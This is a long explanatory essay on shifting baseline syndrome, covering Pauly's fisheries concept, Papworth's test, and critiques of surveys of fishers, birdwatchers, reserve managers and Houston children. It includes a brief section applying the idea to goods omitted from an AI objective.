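# Shifting baseline syndrome and the forgetting of lost goods

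## What a shifting baseline is and how to test for one

Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual change in what people accept as normal during a slow loss. A baseline is the past state against which a person or an institution judges whether things have got better or worse. Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, named the syndrome in 1995 in a one-page essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He complained that his fellow fisheries scientists take the stocks and the mix of species at the start of their careers as the baseline and measure later change from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have fallen further, and the new scientists take that lower level as their baseline. The profession can therefore lose sight of most of the decline even if each scientist measures carefully for forty years.

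Pauly gave two examples. In the 1920s, a colleague's grandfather complained that bluefin tuna, which he could not sell, got tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. By the time Pauly wrote, bluefin had almost vanished from those waters, and a young biologist had little reason to think of them as missing. The other example came from Farley Mowat, a Canadian writer who pieced together early accounts of Canada's North Atlantic coast. He estimated that the mass of fish and other exploitable sea life there had fallen to under 10% of its level two centuries earlier. Pauly considered both examples facts, although scientists would call them anecdotes. He thought that a discipline that discards such facts is left with a record of only the recent past.

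Pauly recalled in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017) that he wrote the essay because a journal editor needed to fill a page after another author failed to deliver. He also repeated his point that astronomers will use an old Sumerian or Chinese record of an eclipse, while fishery scientists reject old anecdotes about bigger fish. The observation itself is older than the 1995 essay. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official who reported in 1903 on whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was unchanged or falling. Opinion changed so evenly with the fishers' age that Dannevig took it as a sign of how matters were "drifting".

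The Songhua River at Harbin, in north-east China, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. According to official figures collected in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025), the river had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and, after a clean-up and restocking, 64 in 2020. A resident who starts from 2000 correctly sees a gain of 30 species, while one who starts from the 1970s correctly sees a loss of 15.

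Soga and Gaston say in *Shifting baseline syndrome* that no single baseline is the correct one, and Pauly himself told Oceana that the choice will always be arbitrary. Using a recent baseline is therefore not a mistake in itself, and is often a practical necessity. Alleway and colleagues say it becomes a syndrome when people regularly set the baseline by their own experience and so discount whatever came before. They also warn of the opposite error, in which people imagine a pristine past that never existed. Colonisers used that picture of untouched land to justify taking land from those who had looked after it for thousands of years.

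### Two neighbouring ideas

Robert Pyle, an American naturalist, had been writing since 1978 about what he called the extinction of experience, the progressive loss of people's direct contact with nature. *Nature matrix* (Pyle 2003) describes it as a cycle. Common plants and animals die out within a person's "radius of reach", the area he or she can get to in everyday life, which is smaller for the poor, the disabled, the very young and the very old. The person gets used to their absence, and the neighbourhood becomes duller. People who recognise less of it care less about it and so do less to protect it, and more species disappear. Pyle asks what the extinction of a condor could mean to "a child who has never known a wren". He therefore places a high value on vacant lots, where a child may dig and catch things, and sometimes rates them above nature reserves with fences and fixed paths.

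Peter Kahn came to the subject from developmental psychology. In *Environmental Amnesia*, he traces his interest to interviews with 72 children in inner-city Houston, published in the same year as Pauly's essay. By the time of *Children's Affiliations with Nature* (2002), he was calling what he thought he had found "environmental generational amnesia", meaning that each generation takes the natural world of its childhood as normal. In *Reflections on*, Kahn (2026) explains the mechanism through Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who held that children build their understanding out of their surroundings. A child in a damaged landscape builds a coherent understanding that is wrong about what a healthy landscape is like. In *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026), Kahn adds that the effect accumulates, because each generation takes as normal a world that the previous one had already let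 decline.

Pauly, Pyle and Kahn each describe a different loss. Pauly's scientists handle fish every working day and know a great deal about them, but they lack a reference point, a figure for what the stock used to be. Pyle's city child lacks contact with nature. Kahn's child lacks a sound sense of what is normal, which can happen even to a child who plays outdoors all day if the outdoors is already degraded. A lack of contact can also shift the baseline, because a person who seldom meets a species is unlikely to notice that it has become rare. Soga and Gaston therefore count the extinction of experience among the causes of shifting baseline syndrome, together with missing historical data and fading knowledge of natural history.

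Many writers, including Soga and Gaston, treat Kahn's term and Pauly's as two names for the same thing. Kahn disagrees because he thinks Pauly assumed that historical records and present knowledge can correct people's sense of what is normal, whereas a sense formed in early childhood is deeper and harder to change. Their disagreement is about how people respond to being told the truth, so evidence has to settle it. If Pauly is right, studying a good chart of past catches should raise anyone's baseline, but if Kahn is right, a reader may memorize the chart and still feel that the present is how things should be.

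### The loss and the perception of the loss

Shifting baseline syndrome is a change in people's perception, but ecologists also speak of a shifted baseline when an ecosystem itself has moved far from its original state. Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, notes that authors often mistake this second meaning for the syndrome, although it concerns only the ecosystem. Soga and Gaston class environmental decline as a condition for the syndrome, not a cause. There must be some change for people to misjudge, but the change alone does not make them misjudge it.

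In Japan, for example, forest covers more than 70% of the land. Several generations ago, most of that was old-growth forest. Timber plantations and other managed woods spread a little further in each generation, and by 2000 they had replaced a large part of the old growth. Anyone looking down from a hill would have seen trees the whole time.

Sometimes everyone notices and regrets a loss, in which case no baseline has shifted. People may also believe in a decline that never took place. Improvements can go unnoticed too, and some researchers speak of "lifting baselines" where nature recovers and people's idea of normal rises with it. So if old and young people disagree about the past in a survey, that alone does not show which of these has happened.

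### The test of Papworth and colleagues

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed a test for the syndrome and tried it on three sets of field data. The test has two conditions. The environment must have changed, and researchers must check people's perceptions against independent records, such as bird counts or catch logs, and find that any change people report agrees with those records. Researchers can then distinguish the two forms of the syndrome by comparing answers across ages. The table presents the test as three questions.

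| Did conditions change, going by the records? | Do perceptions differ by age or experience? | Do perceptions match the records? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Everyone is right about the present; only older people are right about the past | Generational amnesia |
| Yes | No | No: people who lived through the change think the past was like the present | Personal amnesia |
| Yes | No | No: people never noticed the change | Change blindness |
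| Yes | No | Yes | Accurate perception of a change |
| No | Yes | No: some people, often older ones, recall a change | Memory illusion |
| No | No | Yes | Accurate perception of a stable state |

Generational amnesia is the form of the syndrome in which younger people do not know about past conditions because the older people who knew about them did not pass that knowledge on. Personal amnesia is the form in which people who lived through a change forget the earlier conditions. Their idea of normal shifts as conditions change, and they believe that things were always as they are now.

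Change blindness is a failure to notice some or all of a change. A memory illusion is remembering a change that did not happen, or misremembering one that did, for instance as steeper or more recent than it was. Memory illusions can therefore also occur in places that have changed, though the table omits this for simplicity. Gao and colleagues count change blindness and memory illusion as parts of shifting baseline syndrome, while Jones, following Papworth, keeps them separate. The narrower usage has the advantage of distinguishing people who have forgotten a real loss from people who mourn an imaginary one.

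### A worked example

In an invented example, a water company has lowered a white disc into a lake every summer since 1975 and noted the depth at which it disappears. That depth was 6 metres in 1975, 4 in 2000 and 2 in 2025. In 2025 a researcher asks people aged 68, 43 and 18, who have lived on the shore all their lives, how far down one can see now and could see in 1975.

The disc readings show that the lake has changed, which settles the first column. Suppose everyone puts the present figure at about 2 metres. The oldest group say it was 6 metres in 1975, the middle group say 4, which is what they knew at 18, and the youngest say 2. This pattern is generational amnesia, because the answers differ by age and everyone is right about the present, but only the oldest are right about the past.

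If the 68-year-olds also answer 2 metres for 1975, the answers no longer differ by age or match the readings. This is personal amnesia if they knew in 1975 that the water was clear and have since forgotten, and change blindness if they never noticed the water clouding. One round of questions cannot distinguish the two, though an old diary might. If all three groups answer 6 metres, their perception is accurate, and the youngest must have learned the figure from a grandparent or a noticeboard by the jetty.

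The last column matters when the lake has a different history. If the disc had disappeared at 2 metres every summer since 1975 and the three groups still gave 6, 4 and 2 metres, the older residents would have a memory illusion and the youngest would be right about the past. The same answers counted as generational amnesia in the earlier case, and a researcher without the disc readings could not tell the two cases apart.

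Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared age groups or levels of experience. Most of the studies gave no detailed information on past conditions at the site, and the reviewers could not tell how far memory illusion had affected the results. They thought a strong effect unlikely because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. This reasoning addresses the worry that older people invent a decline better than the worry that they exaggerate a real one, which would widen the measured gap between generations.

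The wording of the question also matters. If the researcher at the lake had asked how much clarity the water had lost since each respondent was 18, the correct answers would have been 4 metres for the oldest group, 2 metres for the middle group and none for the youngest. The answers would differ by age even though nobody had forgotten anything. To find out whether young people know about the past, a researcher has to ask people of all ages about the same past date, or about what they consider a normal or healthy lake. In their review, Soga and Gaston included studies that asked what people regard as normal and studies that asked how much change people had perceived, but they described the evidence from perceived change as more indirect.

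The column on age needs two further cautions. First, age often stands in for how long a person has known a place, but the two can differ. A 68-year-old who moved to the lake in 2020 has a baseline of about 2 metres, the same as a teenager's. In a survey of 1,018 people in a new district of Harbin, Gao and colleagues found that how long people had known the area predicted their knowledge of its environment, but age did not. Second, none of the 73 studies followed a population over time. A single survey can show that the young hold a lower baseline than the old, but not whether the whole community's baseline is sinking or the generations differ for some other reason, such as how much time each spends on the water. To find out, someone would have to ask the town the same questions again in 2050.

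### Goods left out of an AI objective

The test can also be applied to losses outside nature. Pyle included the disappearance of cultural and architectural variety in his idea of the extinction of experience, and the writer George Monbiot, in a conversation with Pauly for Oceana, used shifting baselines to explain why people put up with the erosion of democracy. The same reasoning may apply to things that decline because an AI system does not account for them.

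An AI objective is the quantity or goal that developers build or train an AI system to pursue. An omitted good is something worth having for its own sake that the objective gives no weight. Suppose a city lets an AI system control its traffic lights and road layout, with the objective of cutting total travel time. This objective gives no weight to having streets quiet enough for children to play in. Side streets will stay quiet where that adds no travel time, but the system will send cars down them wherever doing so saves time.

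Thirty years on, two things could keep the residents from objecting. One is a shifted baseline, where they believe the streets were always like this. The other is an adaptive preference, which a person has because better options were missing or out of reach. Someone who grew up with traffic at the door may not want a quiet street because they never had the chance to enjoy one. People can have either problem without the other, since the first concerns what they believe about the past and the second what they want. A resident may know from photographs that children once played in the road and not want that back, while her neighbour longs for quiet without knowing that the street ever had it.

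The test can also be hard to apply because it needs an independent record, which may not exist. A city that manages its roads for travel time has much more reason to log travel times than noise levels, so it may have no record of how quiet it used to be. If an AI's objective leaves out a good and that good declines, people may not know to ask for it later.

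## Surveys comparing older and younger people

The largest body of evidence for shifting baseline syndrome comes from surveys that ask older and younger people the same questions. Many of these surveys took place in fishing villages. In 2005 Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues reported on interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They asked which species and fishing grounds had been depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many fishing grounds as young fishers did. On their best day of fishing, old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

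Jones, Turvey, Papworth and colleagues object in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020) that such ratios show a difference in what the generations have lived through, which is not the same as a difference in how they see the past. A man who began fishing in 1955 watched the grouper disappear, so he has more losses to report from his own life than a man who began in 1995, even if the younger man has heard all about them from his father. The figure for the best day is also weak because someone who has fished for fifty years has had many more chances of an exceptional catch than someone who has fished for five. His record would tend to be higher even if the stock had never changed. This could hardly produce a 25-fold gap, but it would widen whatever gap there was.

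The objection does not apply to one result from the Gulf. Few of the young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common or that grounds close to the shore had ever been productive. This is a mistaken belief about the past, which is close to what Pauly had in mind. To confirm that it is mistaken, a researcher would need a record of the old stocks that did not come from fishers. Lozano-Montes, Pitcher and Haggan (2008), in *Shifting environmental and cognitive baselines in the upper Gulf of California*, put the decline there at 60% or more over 50 years, but they based that figure on the knowledge of 49 local fishers, so it cannot be used to check fishers' memories.

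### Fishers in a place with records

For *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014), Bender, Machado and colleagues interviewed 214 fishers in 2007 and 2008 in Arraial do Cabo, a town on the coast of Rio de Janeiro state in Brazil. They could compare the interviews with 16 years of landing records for bluefish, the most important catch, and with divers' counts of reef fish from 1992 to 2012. They grouped the fishers by method and years of practice, then asked each to name the overfished species in the area. The table gives the average number of species named.

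| Method | Beginners | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook and line | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Beach seine (a net hauled in from the shore) | 2.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Spear | 1.4 | 5.8 | 8.9 |

The records support the experienced fishers on the direction of change. Bluefish landings per hour of fishing fell over the 16 years. The divers had counted fewer and fewer groupers since 1997, and after 1995 they no longer saw one large parrotfish, *Scarus trispinosus*, on their survey lines. The line fishers recalled that a good catch of bluefish was 1,200 kg in the 1960s and 970 kg in the 1980s, compared with 370 kg at the time of the interviews. No landing records from the 1960s exist to confirm the highest figure, but the later decline is well supported.

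Many of the beginners knew that stocks had fallen. Among all the fishers, 177 said that the fish they caught had become scarcer and 37 did not, so at least 33 of the 70 beginners must have reported a decline. But beginners saw the damage as less widespread than their elders did, naming two spoiled fishing sites where experienced line fishers named eleven.

Because spearfishing is a young trade in Arraial do Cabo, Bender and colleagues counted spearfishers as beginners up to eight years and as experienced after fifteen. For the other two methods, the limits were sixteen and thirty. The gap between beginners and veterans was just as wide among spearfishers, although their careers go back half as far. If the gap came only from veterans having known a richer sea, it should have been narrower among spearfishers, unless reef fish declined unusually fast. They may have, but people who have spent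 longer in a trade also know more species and places, and can therefore name more of anything. A question about species that were still plentiful would have shown how much of the gap was due to general knowledge.

### Animals the young had never heard of

Asking people whether they have heard of an animal avoids part of this difficulty, because they can know it existed without having seen it. In *Rapidly shifting baselines in Yangtze fishing communities*, Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010) asked about two large animals of China's Yangtze River, the baiji and the Chinese paddlefish. The baiji is a river dolphin that an expedition failed to find in 2006. The paddlefish could grow to seven metres, and its population collapsed in the 1980s. According to Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010), the team interviewed 599 people aged between 22 and 90. They prompted each person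 with photographs, local names and a spoken description.

Almost 90% of those surveyed had heard of the baiji and 66% had heard of the paddlefish. Those who had not tended to be young. Among people who had started fishing after 1996, 23% did not know of the baiji and more than 70% did not know of the paddlefish. Samuel Turvey, who led the work, told Mongabay that old men would explain how to catch a paddlefish on a long line or what baiji tasted like, while a fisherman of 30 or 40 sitting a couple of metres away would have no idea what they were talking about.

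This survey is stronger evidence of generational amnesia than a count of depleted species. Everyone answered the same question about the same animals, there is evidence besides the fishers' accounts that those animals disappeared, and the old men are very unlikely to have imagined the paddlefish. But the answers are only yes or no, and a young fisher who has heard of the baiji may still not know how many there once were.

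By 1996 the paddlefish population had collapsed and the baiji was nearly extinct, but most of the newer fishers knew of the baiji and few knew of the paddlefish. The baiji figured in legends along the river and received a good deal of attention from conservationists. The paddlefish was important for trade and food until the 1980s, but hardly anyone campaigned for it, and Mongabay suggests that this is probably why people forgot it sooner. Two species are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast fits Turvey's account, in which communities forget because older members stop telling younger ones about what used to live there. More than 90% of the fishermen did not want their children to take up fishing, which must leave fewer occasions to tell them about these species.

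### Birds in Yorkshire and in south-east England

Papworth and colleagues tried their test in three places. In Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, they asked hunters about game animals. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) lists the results among several studies in which younger people often underestimated how far a resource had declined. In the third place, a village in Yorkshire, in northern England, 50 people named the three most common birds at the time of the survey and in the past, and 36% gave the same three birds for both periods.

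Papworth and colleagues took this as a sign of personal amnesia. Some of the 18 villagers may have forgotten the earlier mix of birds, but others may never have noticed it, or may have repeated their first answer because they had no better one. Jones and colleagues note that the study covered a small area and relied on a short run of bird counts, which limits what anyone could learn from it about the causes.

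Jones and colleagues therefore ran a larger survey online in the summer of 2018. They analysed the answers of 330 people in south-east England, the part of the country with the best bird counts, which ran from 1966 to 2017. They chose ten species that most people can recognise. Among them, tree pipits had declined in England by 86% over roughly half a century, cuckoos by 77% and house sparrows by 70%, while collared doves had increased fourfold.

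Respondents ranked the birds they recognised from most to least common in their local area, once for the present and once for the year they were 18. The researchers ranked the same birds using counts from each respondent's county in those two years. For each year, they calculated the correlation between the respondent's ranking and the one based on counts, which is 1 when the two match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

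People of all ages judged present bird numbers about equally well. For past numbers, agreement with the counts rose by 0.007 per year of age, so a 70-year-old would score about 0.35 higher than an otherwise similar 20-year-old. Older respondents did better even though they had to think back much further, over a period in which more had changed. Jones and colleagues conclude that the baseline for judging bird numbers is shifting with each generation.

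The answers do not fully support that conclusion. The survey showed that older people described their own youth more accurately than younger people described theirs. Respondents were asked about the year they turned 18, which was 1966 for a 70-year-old and 2016 for a 20-year-old. Nobody asked the 20-year-olds what birds were common in 1966, so the survey did not test whether they knew less about that time than their elders. To explain the difference in accuracy, Jones and colleagues suggest that memories from early life may be unusually durable, or that older generations may have had more contact with nature as children, although the survey found no difference by age in how much contact people have now.

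Another explanation does not involve forgetting. People of every age may have much the same picture of which birds are common, with the house sparrow near the top, and this picture may fit the counts of the 1970s better than those of the 2010s. Older people would then score higher simply because the researchers compared their answers with older counts. Across all ages, people's rankings of the past agreed with the records better than their rankings of the present did, which is at least compatible with this explanation.

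Respondents also said whether each bird had increased, declined or stayed the same since they were 18, and age made no difference to their scores. People who recognised more species scored higher, partly because each species they recognised gave them another chance to score. They also tended to rank present-day birds more accurately. Those who recognised many birds tended to say they had learned from personal experience and books, which suggests that a young person who reads about birds can know more about them than an older person who pays them no attention.

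Jones and colleagues found personal amnesia in only 4 of the 199 people (2%) who had lived in the region both at 18 and in 2018, but they defined it more strictly than the Yorkshire study did. They counted only people who put the birds in exactly the same order for both dates and whose order also matched the present counts perfectly. Thirty-seven people (19%) met the first condition, which is the figure to compare with the 36% in Yorkshire. The four who met both conditions were all 40 or younger, so they had less change to forget. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people lose track of changes they have lived through. The sample may also make the public seem more aware of change than it is, since the researchers recruited through conservation charities, academics and birdwatching groups.

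### Two places where the gap did not appear

Da Silva and colleagues expected the syndrome to be worse where a forest was more damaged. They compared two communities among the sugarcane fields of Pernambuco, in north-east Brazil. Sítio Cutia is beside woodland damaged by fires, logging and fuel gathering, while Sítio Limeirinha is beside 84 hectares of forest guarded by a sugar company. In 2023 the researchers showed pictures of ten native medicinal trees to 85 adults in Sítio Cutia and 125 in Sítio Limeirinha. They asked whether the availability of each tree had increased, decreased or stayed the same since the person's childhood or first contact with it.

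The answers did not differ by age in either community. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that older people have kept teaching younger ones about the trees, which also grow in small orchards and so remain familiar even where the forest is in poor shape. They contrast this with the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. Other researchers found that younger Tsimane saw fewer declines in trees, fish, birds and game than their elders did.

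The result is weaker evidence against the syndrome than it may look. The answers recorded the direction of change but not its size, so a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old could both say that a tree had become scarcer while having very different losses in mind. The researchers had no counts of the trees, so they could not tell who was right. Long-term residents of Sítio Limeirinha say that the guarded forest has hardly changed in decades. If they are right, there was little change there for young people to be unaware of. The measure of forest loss is also odd, because it averages codes for the year in which satellites detected a loss, so a patch cleared late counts for more than one cleared early.

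The number of medicinal trees people listed did differ by age. In Sítio Limeirinha, each ten-year age group between 38 and 77 named significantly more species than those aged 18 to 27. In Sítio Cutia, only two of the older groups named significantly more, and only compared with people aged 28 to 37. Da Silva and colleagues describe knowledge as fairly consistent across ages, which seems to understate the differences in Sítio Limeirinha.

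Da Silva and colleagues also mapped who had taught whom. They concluded that teaching in the damaged-forest village depended more heavily on a few well-connected age groups, so losing those groups would interrupt it. Each map contained only seven age groups, which is little evidence for a forecast. They call the study exploratory because it covered one community of each kind.

A more serious challenge comes from a study of people who manage nature reserves, the closest counterparts on land to the fisheries scientists whom Pauly accused. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) interviewed wardens, ecologists, site managers and volunteers across England, 44 of whom completed the questionnaire. For the main comparison, they formed 18 pairs, each with a more experienced and a less experienced person from the same reserve.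 On average, the more experienced people had first visited their reserve 26 years earlier, and the less experienced people 7 years earlier.

The interviews covered six bird species. Skylarks, marsh tits and nightingales had declined across England (nightingales by 93% in half a century), while blackcaps, nuthatches and buzzards had increased. For each species, the managers estimated how many pairs lived on the reserve and how many could live there if the staff managed the land for that species alone. They also gave a desirable target that left room for other wildlife. If shifting baseline syndrome were present, the junior managers should have given lower figures for the declining birds. The researchers found no significant effect of experience on any of the three figures for any species.

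The one exception was that managers with more experience gave the nuthatch a higher priority when ranking the six birds, although its numbers had been rising. Jones, Turvey and Papworth suggest that the older managers remembered when nuthatches were scarce and remained cautious about them, while newcomers took the present abundance as normal. If so, the baseline had moved upwards. But with six species and several tests on each, a single positive result could easily be chance.

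A study of only 18 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large. The researchers estimated that confirming the small differences they saw would have taken 204 pairs for the maximum number of nightingales and 9,600 for the skylark target. They estimated that England has only about 250 suitable reserves, and argued that an effect too small to detect even in a survey of all of them would hardly matter in practice. This is reasonable for the skylark, but the estimates come from the same 18 pairs, which are too few to measure a difference precisely. A large effect among managers is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. In her thesis, Jones also warns that samples with a narrow range of experience needed up to 45% more people to reach the same statistical power in her bird surveys.

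The researchers also cited national declines and increases without checking whether each bird had followed the same trend on each reserve. A well-run reserve may have kept its nightingales while the rest of the country lost them. The managers estimated how many birds there could be rather than how many there had been, and the more experienced managers were often uncomfortable with such a hypothetical question.

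### Whether records and training explain the managers' answers

Jones, Turvey and Papworth think the managers may resist the syndrome because they do not depend on their own memories. Anyone can consult national bird counts going back to the 1960s and good histories of British birds. New staff also learn from older staff, and they often set the reserve's targets together. If the researchers are right, a 23-year-old warden can have a baseline from before she was born. Earlier studies of managers elsewhere also found little sign of the syndrome, which makes it less likely that the result from these 18 reserves is due to chance.

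The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, as they did not measure how often the managers consulted old counts or how well they had been trained. The 2018 bird survey is some evidence that access to records is not enough, because its respondents could have looked up the same national counts and their accuracy about the past still varied with age. Unlike those respondents, the managers use such figures at work. Testing whether this protects them would require comparing pairs on reserves that have long records with pairs on reserves that have none.

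Two managers can also agree because they share the same mistaken baseline. Suppose a reserve's first bird survey dates from 1990, and both the senior manager and the trainee treat its skylark count as normal. They give the same target, and a researcher who compares them finds no effect of experience, though neither knows how many skylarks the fields held in 1950. Training passes on whatever baseline the organisation has. This is a version of Pauly's original complaint about fisheries science.

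The managers knew that much goes unrecorded. "Things that we think we will remember are never recorded", one of them told the interviewers. Three others said that the shortage of money and paid posts made it harder to pass knowledge on. Their case is encouraging within limits, since it suggests that an institution can keep its younger members from drifting away from the older ones if somebody counts the thing in question and new staff have to look at the counts. If nobody has thought to include a good in an AI objective, there may be no counts of it and no requirement to look at them. Young people's knowledge of that good may then be closer to what the young Yangtze fishers knew about the paddlefish.

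### Counting the studies together

Soga and Gaston's 2024 review shows how common the age gap is. They found 843 papers in a database search, read 198 of them in full, looked for others elsewhere, and ended with 73 studies from 30 countries. Some studies covered more than one thing, such as fish and rainfall, so they counted 77 measures of perception. About four fifths of the measures came from people who live off the land or the sea, mostly farmers and fishers.

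The studies' questions and statistics differed too much to average the results, so the reviewers used vote counting, in which each measure counts as one vote based on the direction of its result. A measure counted as a vote for "older people hold higher baselines" if older people reported better past conditions or more decline than younger people, whether or not the difference was statistically significant. If a measure produced several results, more than 70% of them had to point the same way. Otherwise, the reviewers classed the measure as unclear.

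| Subject | Measures | Older people hold higher baselines | Younger people hold higher baselines | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 9 | 13 |

Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 (86%) went the way the syndrome predicts. If each measure were equally likely to go either way, about 32 would do so, and a count as high as 55 would almost never occur. Leaving out the 13 unclear measures raises the proportion, but the overall pattern holds without this exclusion. If all 13 are counted against the prediction, the result is 55 of 77, which is still well beyond chance. For climate change alone, the same method gives 24 of 42, which is little better than chance.

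Vote counting measures how often a result occurs, not how large it is. A survey of 20 fishers counts as much as a survey of 2,000, and a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one. The differences varied enormously. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who saw water becoming dirtier and scarcer was over 70% lower among the young than among the old. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers thought that over 80% fewer seafloor species had been depleted than the oldest fishers did. Other studies found almost no difference. Soga and Gaston could not work out an average difference, and the figure of 86% is a share of measures, not the size of a gap.

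The coin is also a questionable comparison for many of these measures, because older and younger people may not be equally likely to report more decline even if nobody has forgotten anything. Where conditions have kept getting worse, as at the invented lake, older people have seen more decline and are right to report more. Papworth's objection to the Gulf of California ratios therefore applies to every measure that asked people how much change they had seen. The 55 votes are good evidence that the generations differ in what they report, but weaker evidence that the younger one is wrong about the past.

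### How good the underlying studies were

Soga and Gaston scored the studies on a standard survey checklist, which they adapted to their subject. The average score was 2.0 out of 5, at the bottom of the range they call moderate. About three quarters of the samples represented the local population at least roughly, but only about 16% of the studies justified their sample size. None compared the people who answered with those who declined, so talkative older fishermen, for example, may be overrepresented. Only half of the studies accounted for any other factor that might explain a difference by age, such as sex.

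Publication bias could also have raised the count, since researchers are more likely to write up a study that finds the expected result, and editors are more likely to publish it. Soga and Gaston suspect this particularly in fisheries, where the idea originated and where researchers often set out to find a difference by age. The table is consistent with that suspicion, since 22 of the 23 measures on natural resources agreed with the hypothesis, while the climate studies produced 7 results in the opposite direction and 11 unclear ones.

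Factors other than bias could also explain this pattern. Fish stocks have collapsed in many places, so older and younger people have more to disagree about. Most of the climate studies took place in poorer countries, where farmers lose part of their harvest in a bad rainy season and young people have good reason to notice the weather. The reviewers tried to limit the bias by excluding a study that had left out its non-significant results, but they could not count unpublished papers.

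The votes also cannot rule out memory illusion, which is probably a bigger problem for some subjects than others. Rainfall varies from year to year, and a farmer can easily remember a wet childhood that would not show up in rain gauge records. It is harder to imagine how the crews of a whole fleet could wrongly remember landing three times as much bluefish in a day. A few of the studies in the review did have detailed past records, including work on the climate of Chile and Nepal.

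### Why a single survey cannot show a decline

None of the 73 studies surveyed the same population again later. Everyone who is 25 in a 2025 survey was born around 2000, so a researcher cannot tell from that survey alone whether they know little because they are young or because of when they grew up.

In a hypothetical fishing town in 2025, 25-year-old fishers can name 2 species that used to be common there, 45-year-olds can name 6, and 65-year-olds can name 10. The table shows three possible results of a repeat survey in 2045, assuming equal numbers in each age group.

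| Survey | Aged 25 | Aged 45 | Aged 65 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 2045, if each generation knows less than the last and never catches up | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2045, if people learn as they get older | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 2045, if generations differ but the newest has learned from its elders | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

If each generation knows less than the last, as Pauly described, the average number of species the town's fishers know will fall by more than half as the old fishers die. If people instead learn as they get older, every fisher starts out knowing 2 species and picks up the rest from years of talk on the quay. The young of 2025 will then know as much as their grandparents by the time they are 65, and no knowledge will be lost.

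In the last row, the generations keep the differences they had when they were young, but those differences follow no steady trend. For example, the fishers born around 2000 may have grown up when the town was sending its children to boarding school, while the next group spent their summers on the boats. Soga and Gaston call this sort of case a cohort effect, in which knowledge differs between people born at different times but the population's average stays the same.

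All three histories give the same answers in 2025. Neither larger samples nor better records of the fish would distinguish them, because the missing information is what people in the same town will say later or said before. Some of that information can still be collected. The youngest fishers whom Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed in the Gulf of California are now some twenty years older. A researcher could ask them the old questions again, along with people now starting out in the same villages, to see whether they had learned what their elders knew.

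## Kahn's interviews with children and experiments with artificial nature

Peter Kahn believes that people form their idea of a normal environment in childhood. Surveys of adult fishers and farmers can record that idea but not how it formed, so his evidence starts with children. In the early 1990s he worked at the University of Houston, and he recalled in the University of Washington's *World gets bleaker for our children, contends psychologist* that on many mornings he woke "overpowered by the smell of oil refineries".

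### The Houston interviews

For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995), Kahn and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 first, third and fifth graders (aged about seven, nine and eleven) from a poor Black neighbourhood in Houston. They asked the children whether they knew of environmental problems, discussed them at home, valued nature and did anything to help. They also described an imaginary case of people polluting a waterway, and asked whether that would be wrong and why. Most of the children thought it would be wrong. They mainly gave reasons to do with people, and only occasionally argued that nature mattered for its own sake.

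The study is best known for the answers to two simpler questions. Kahn later reported that two-thirds of the 72 children said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain them well. But only one-third thought their own city, Houston, had either.

If the 24 were all among the 48, then half of the children who knew about pollution recognised it in Houston. Kahn leaves this half out of his later retellings. He told Tricoles (2023), in *How Environmental Generational Amnesia Affects Our Mental Health*, that the children had answered, "No, we don't have pollution here," and he gave Venkatesh much the same account in *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*.

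The children cared about dirty air. One said it "really bothers me because that could be another person's life". So the answers do not suggest an adaptive preference, in which children no longer want clean air because they have never had it. If they were wrong about anything, it was how dirty the air was where they lived.

### How Kahn got from Houston to a theory

Kahn argued that people understand pollution by comparing dirty places with cleaner ones, and that these children had seen few cleaner places. He had known one himself, having ridden his horse as a teenager deep into the wilderness of Northern California, on a route that he says development has since made impossible. He generalised from the Houston children's answers to environmental generational amnesia, in which each generation takes the environment of its childhood as normal, even though that environment is more degraded than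 the one before.

The interviews support only the start of this argument. They show that many children who knew about pollution did not think Houston had any. Kahn suggested that this was because they had nothing cleaner to compare it with, but he did not test this explanation. Nobody had asked Houston children the same questions thirty years earlier, and Kahn and Friedman did not compare the answers with measurements of the city's air and water over time. The study therefore cannot meet the conditions that Papworth and colleagues later set for identifying the syndrome. The interviews do not rule out that the children's parents grew up with dirtier air, in which case the children's idea of normal would have been an improvement on their parents'.

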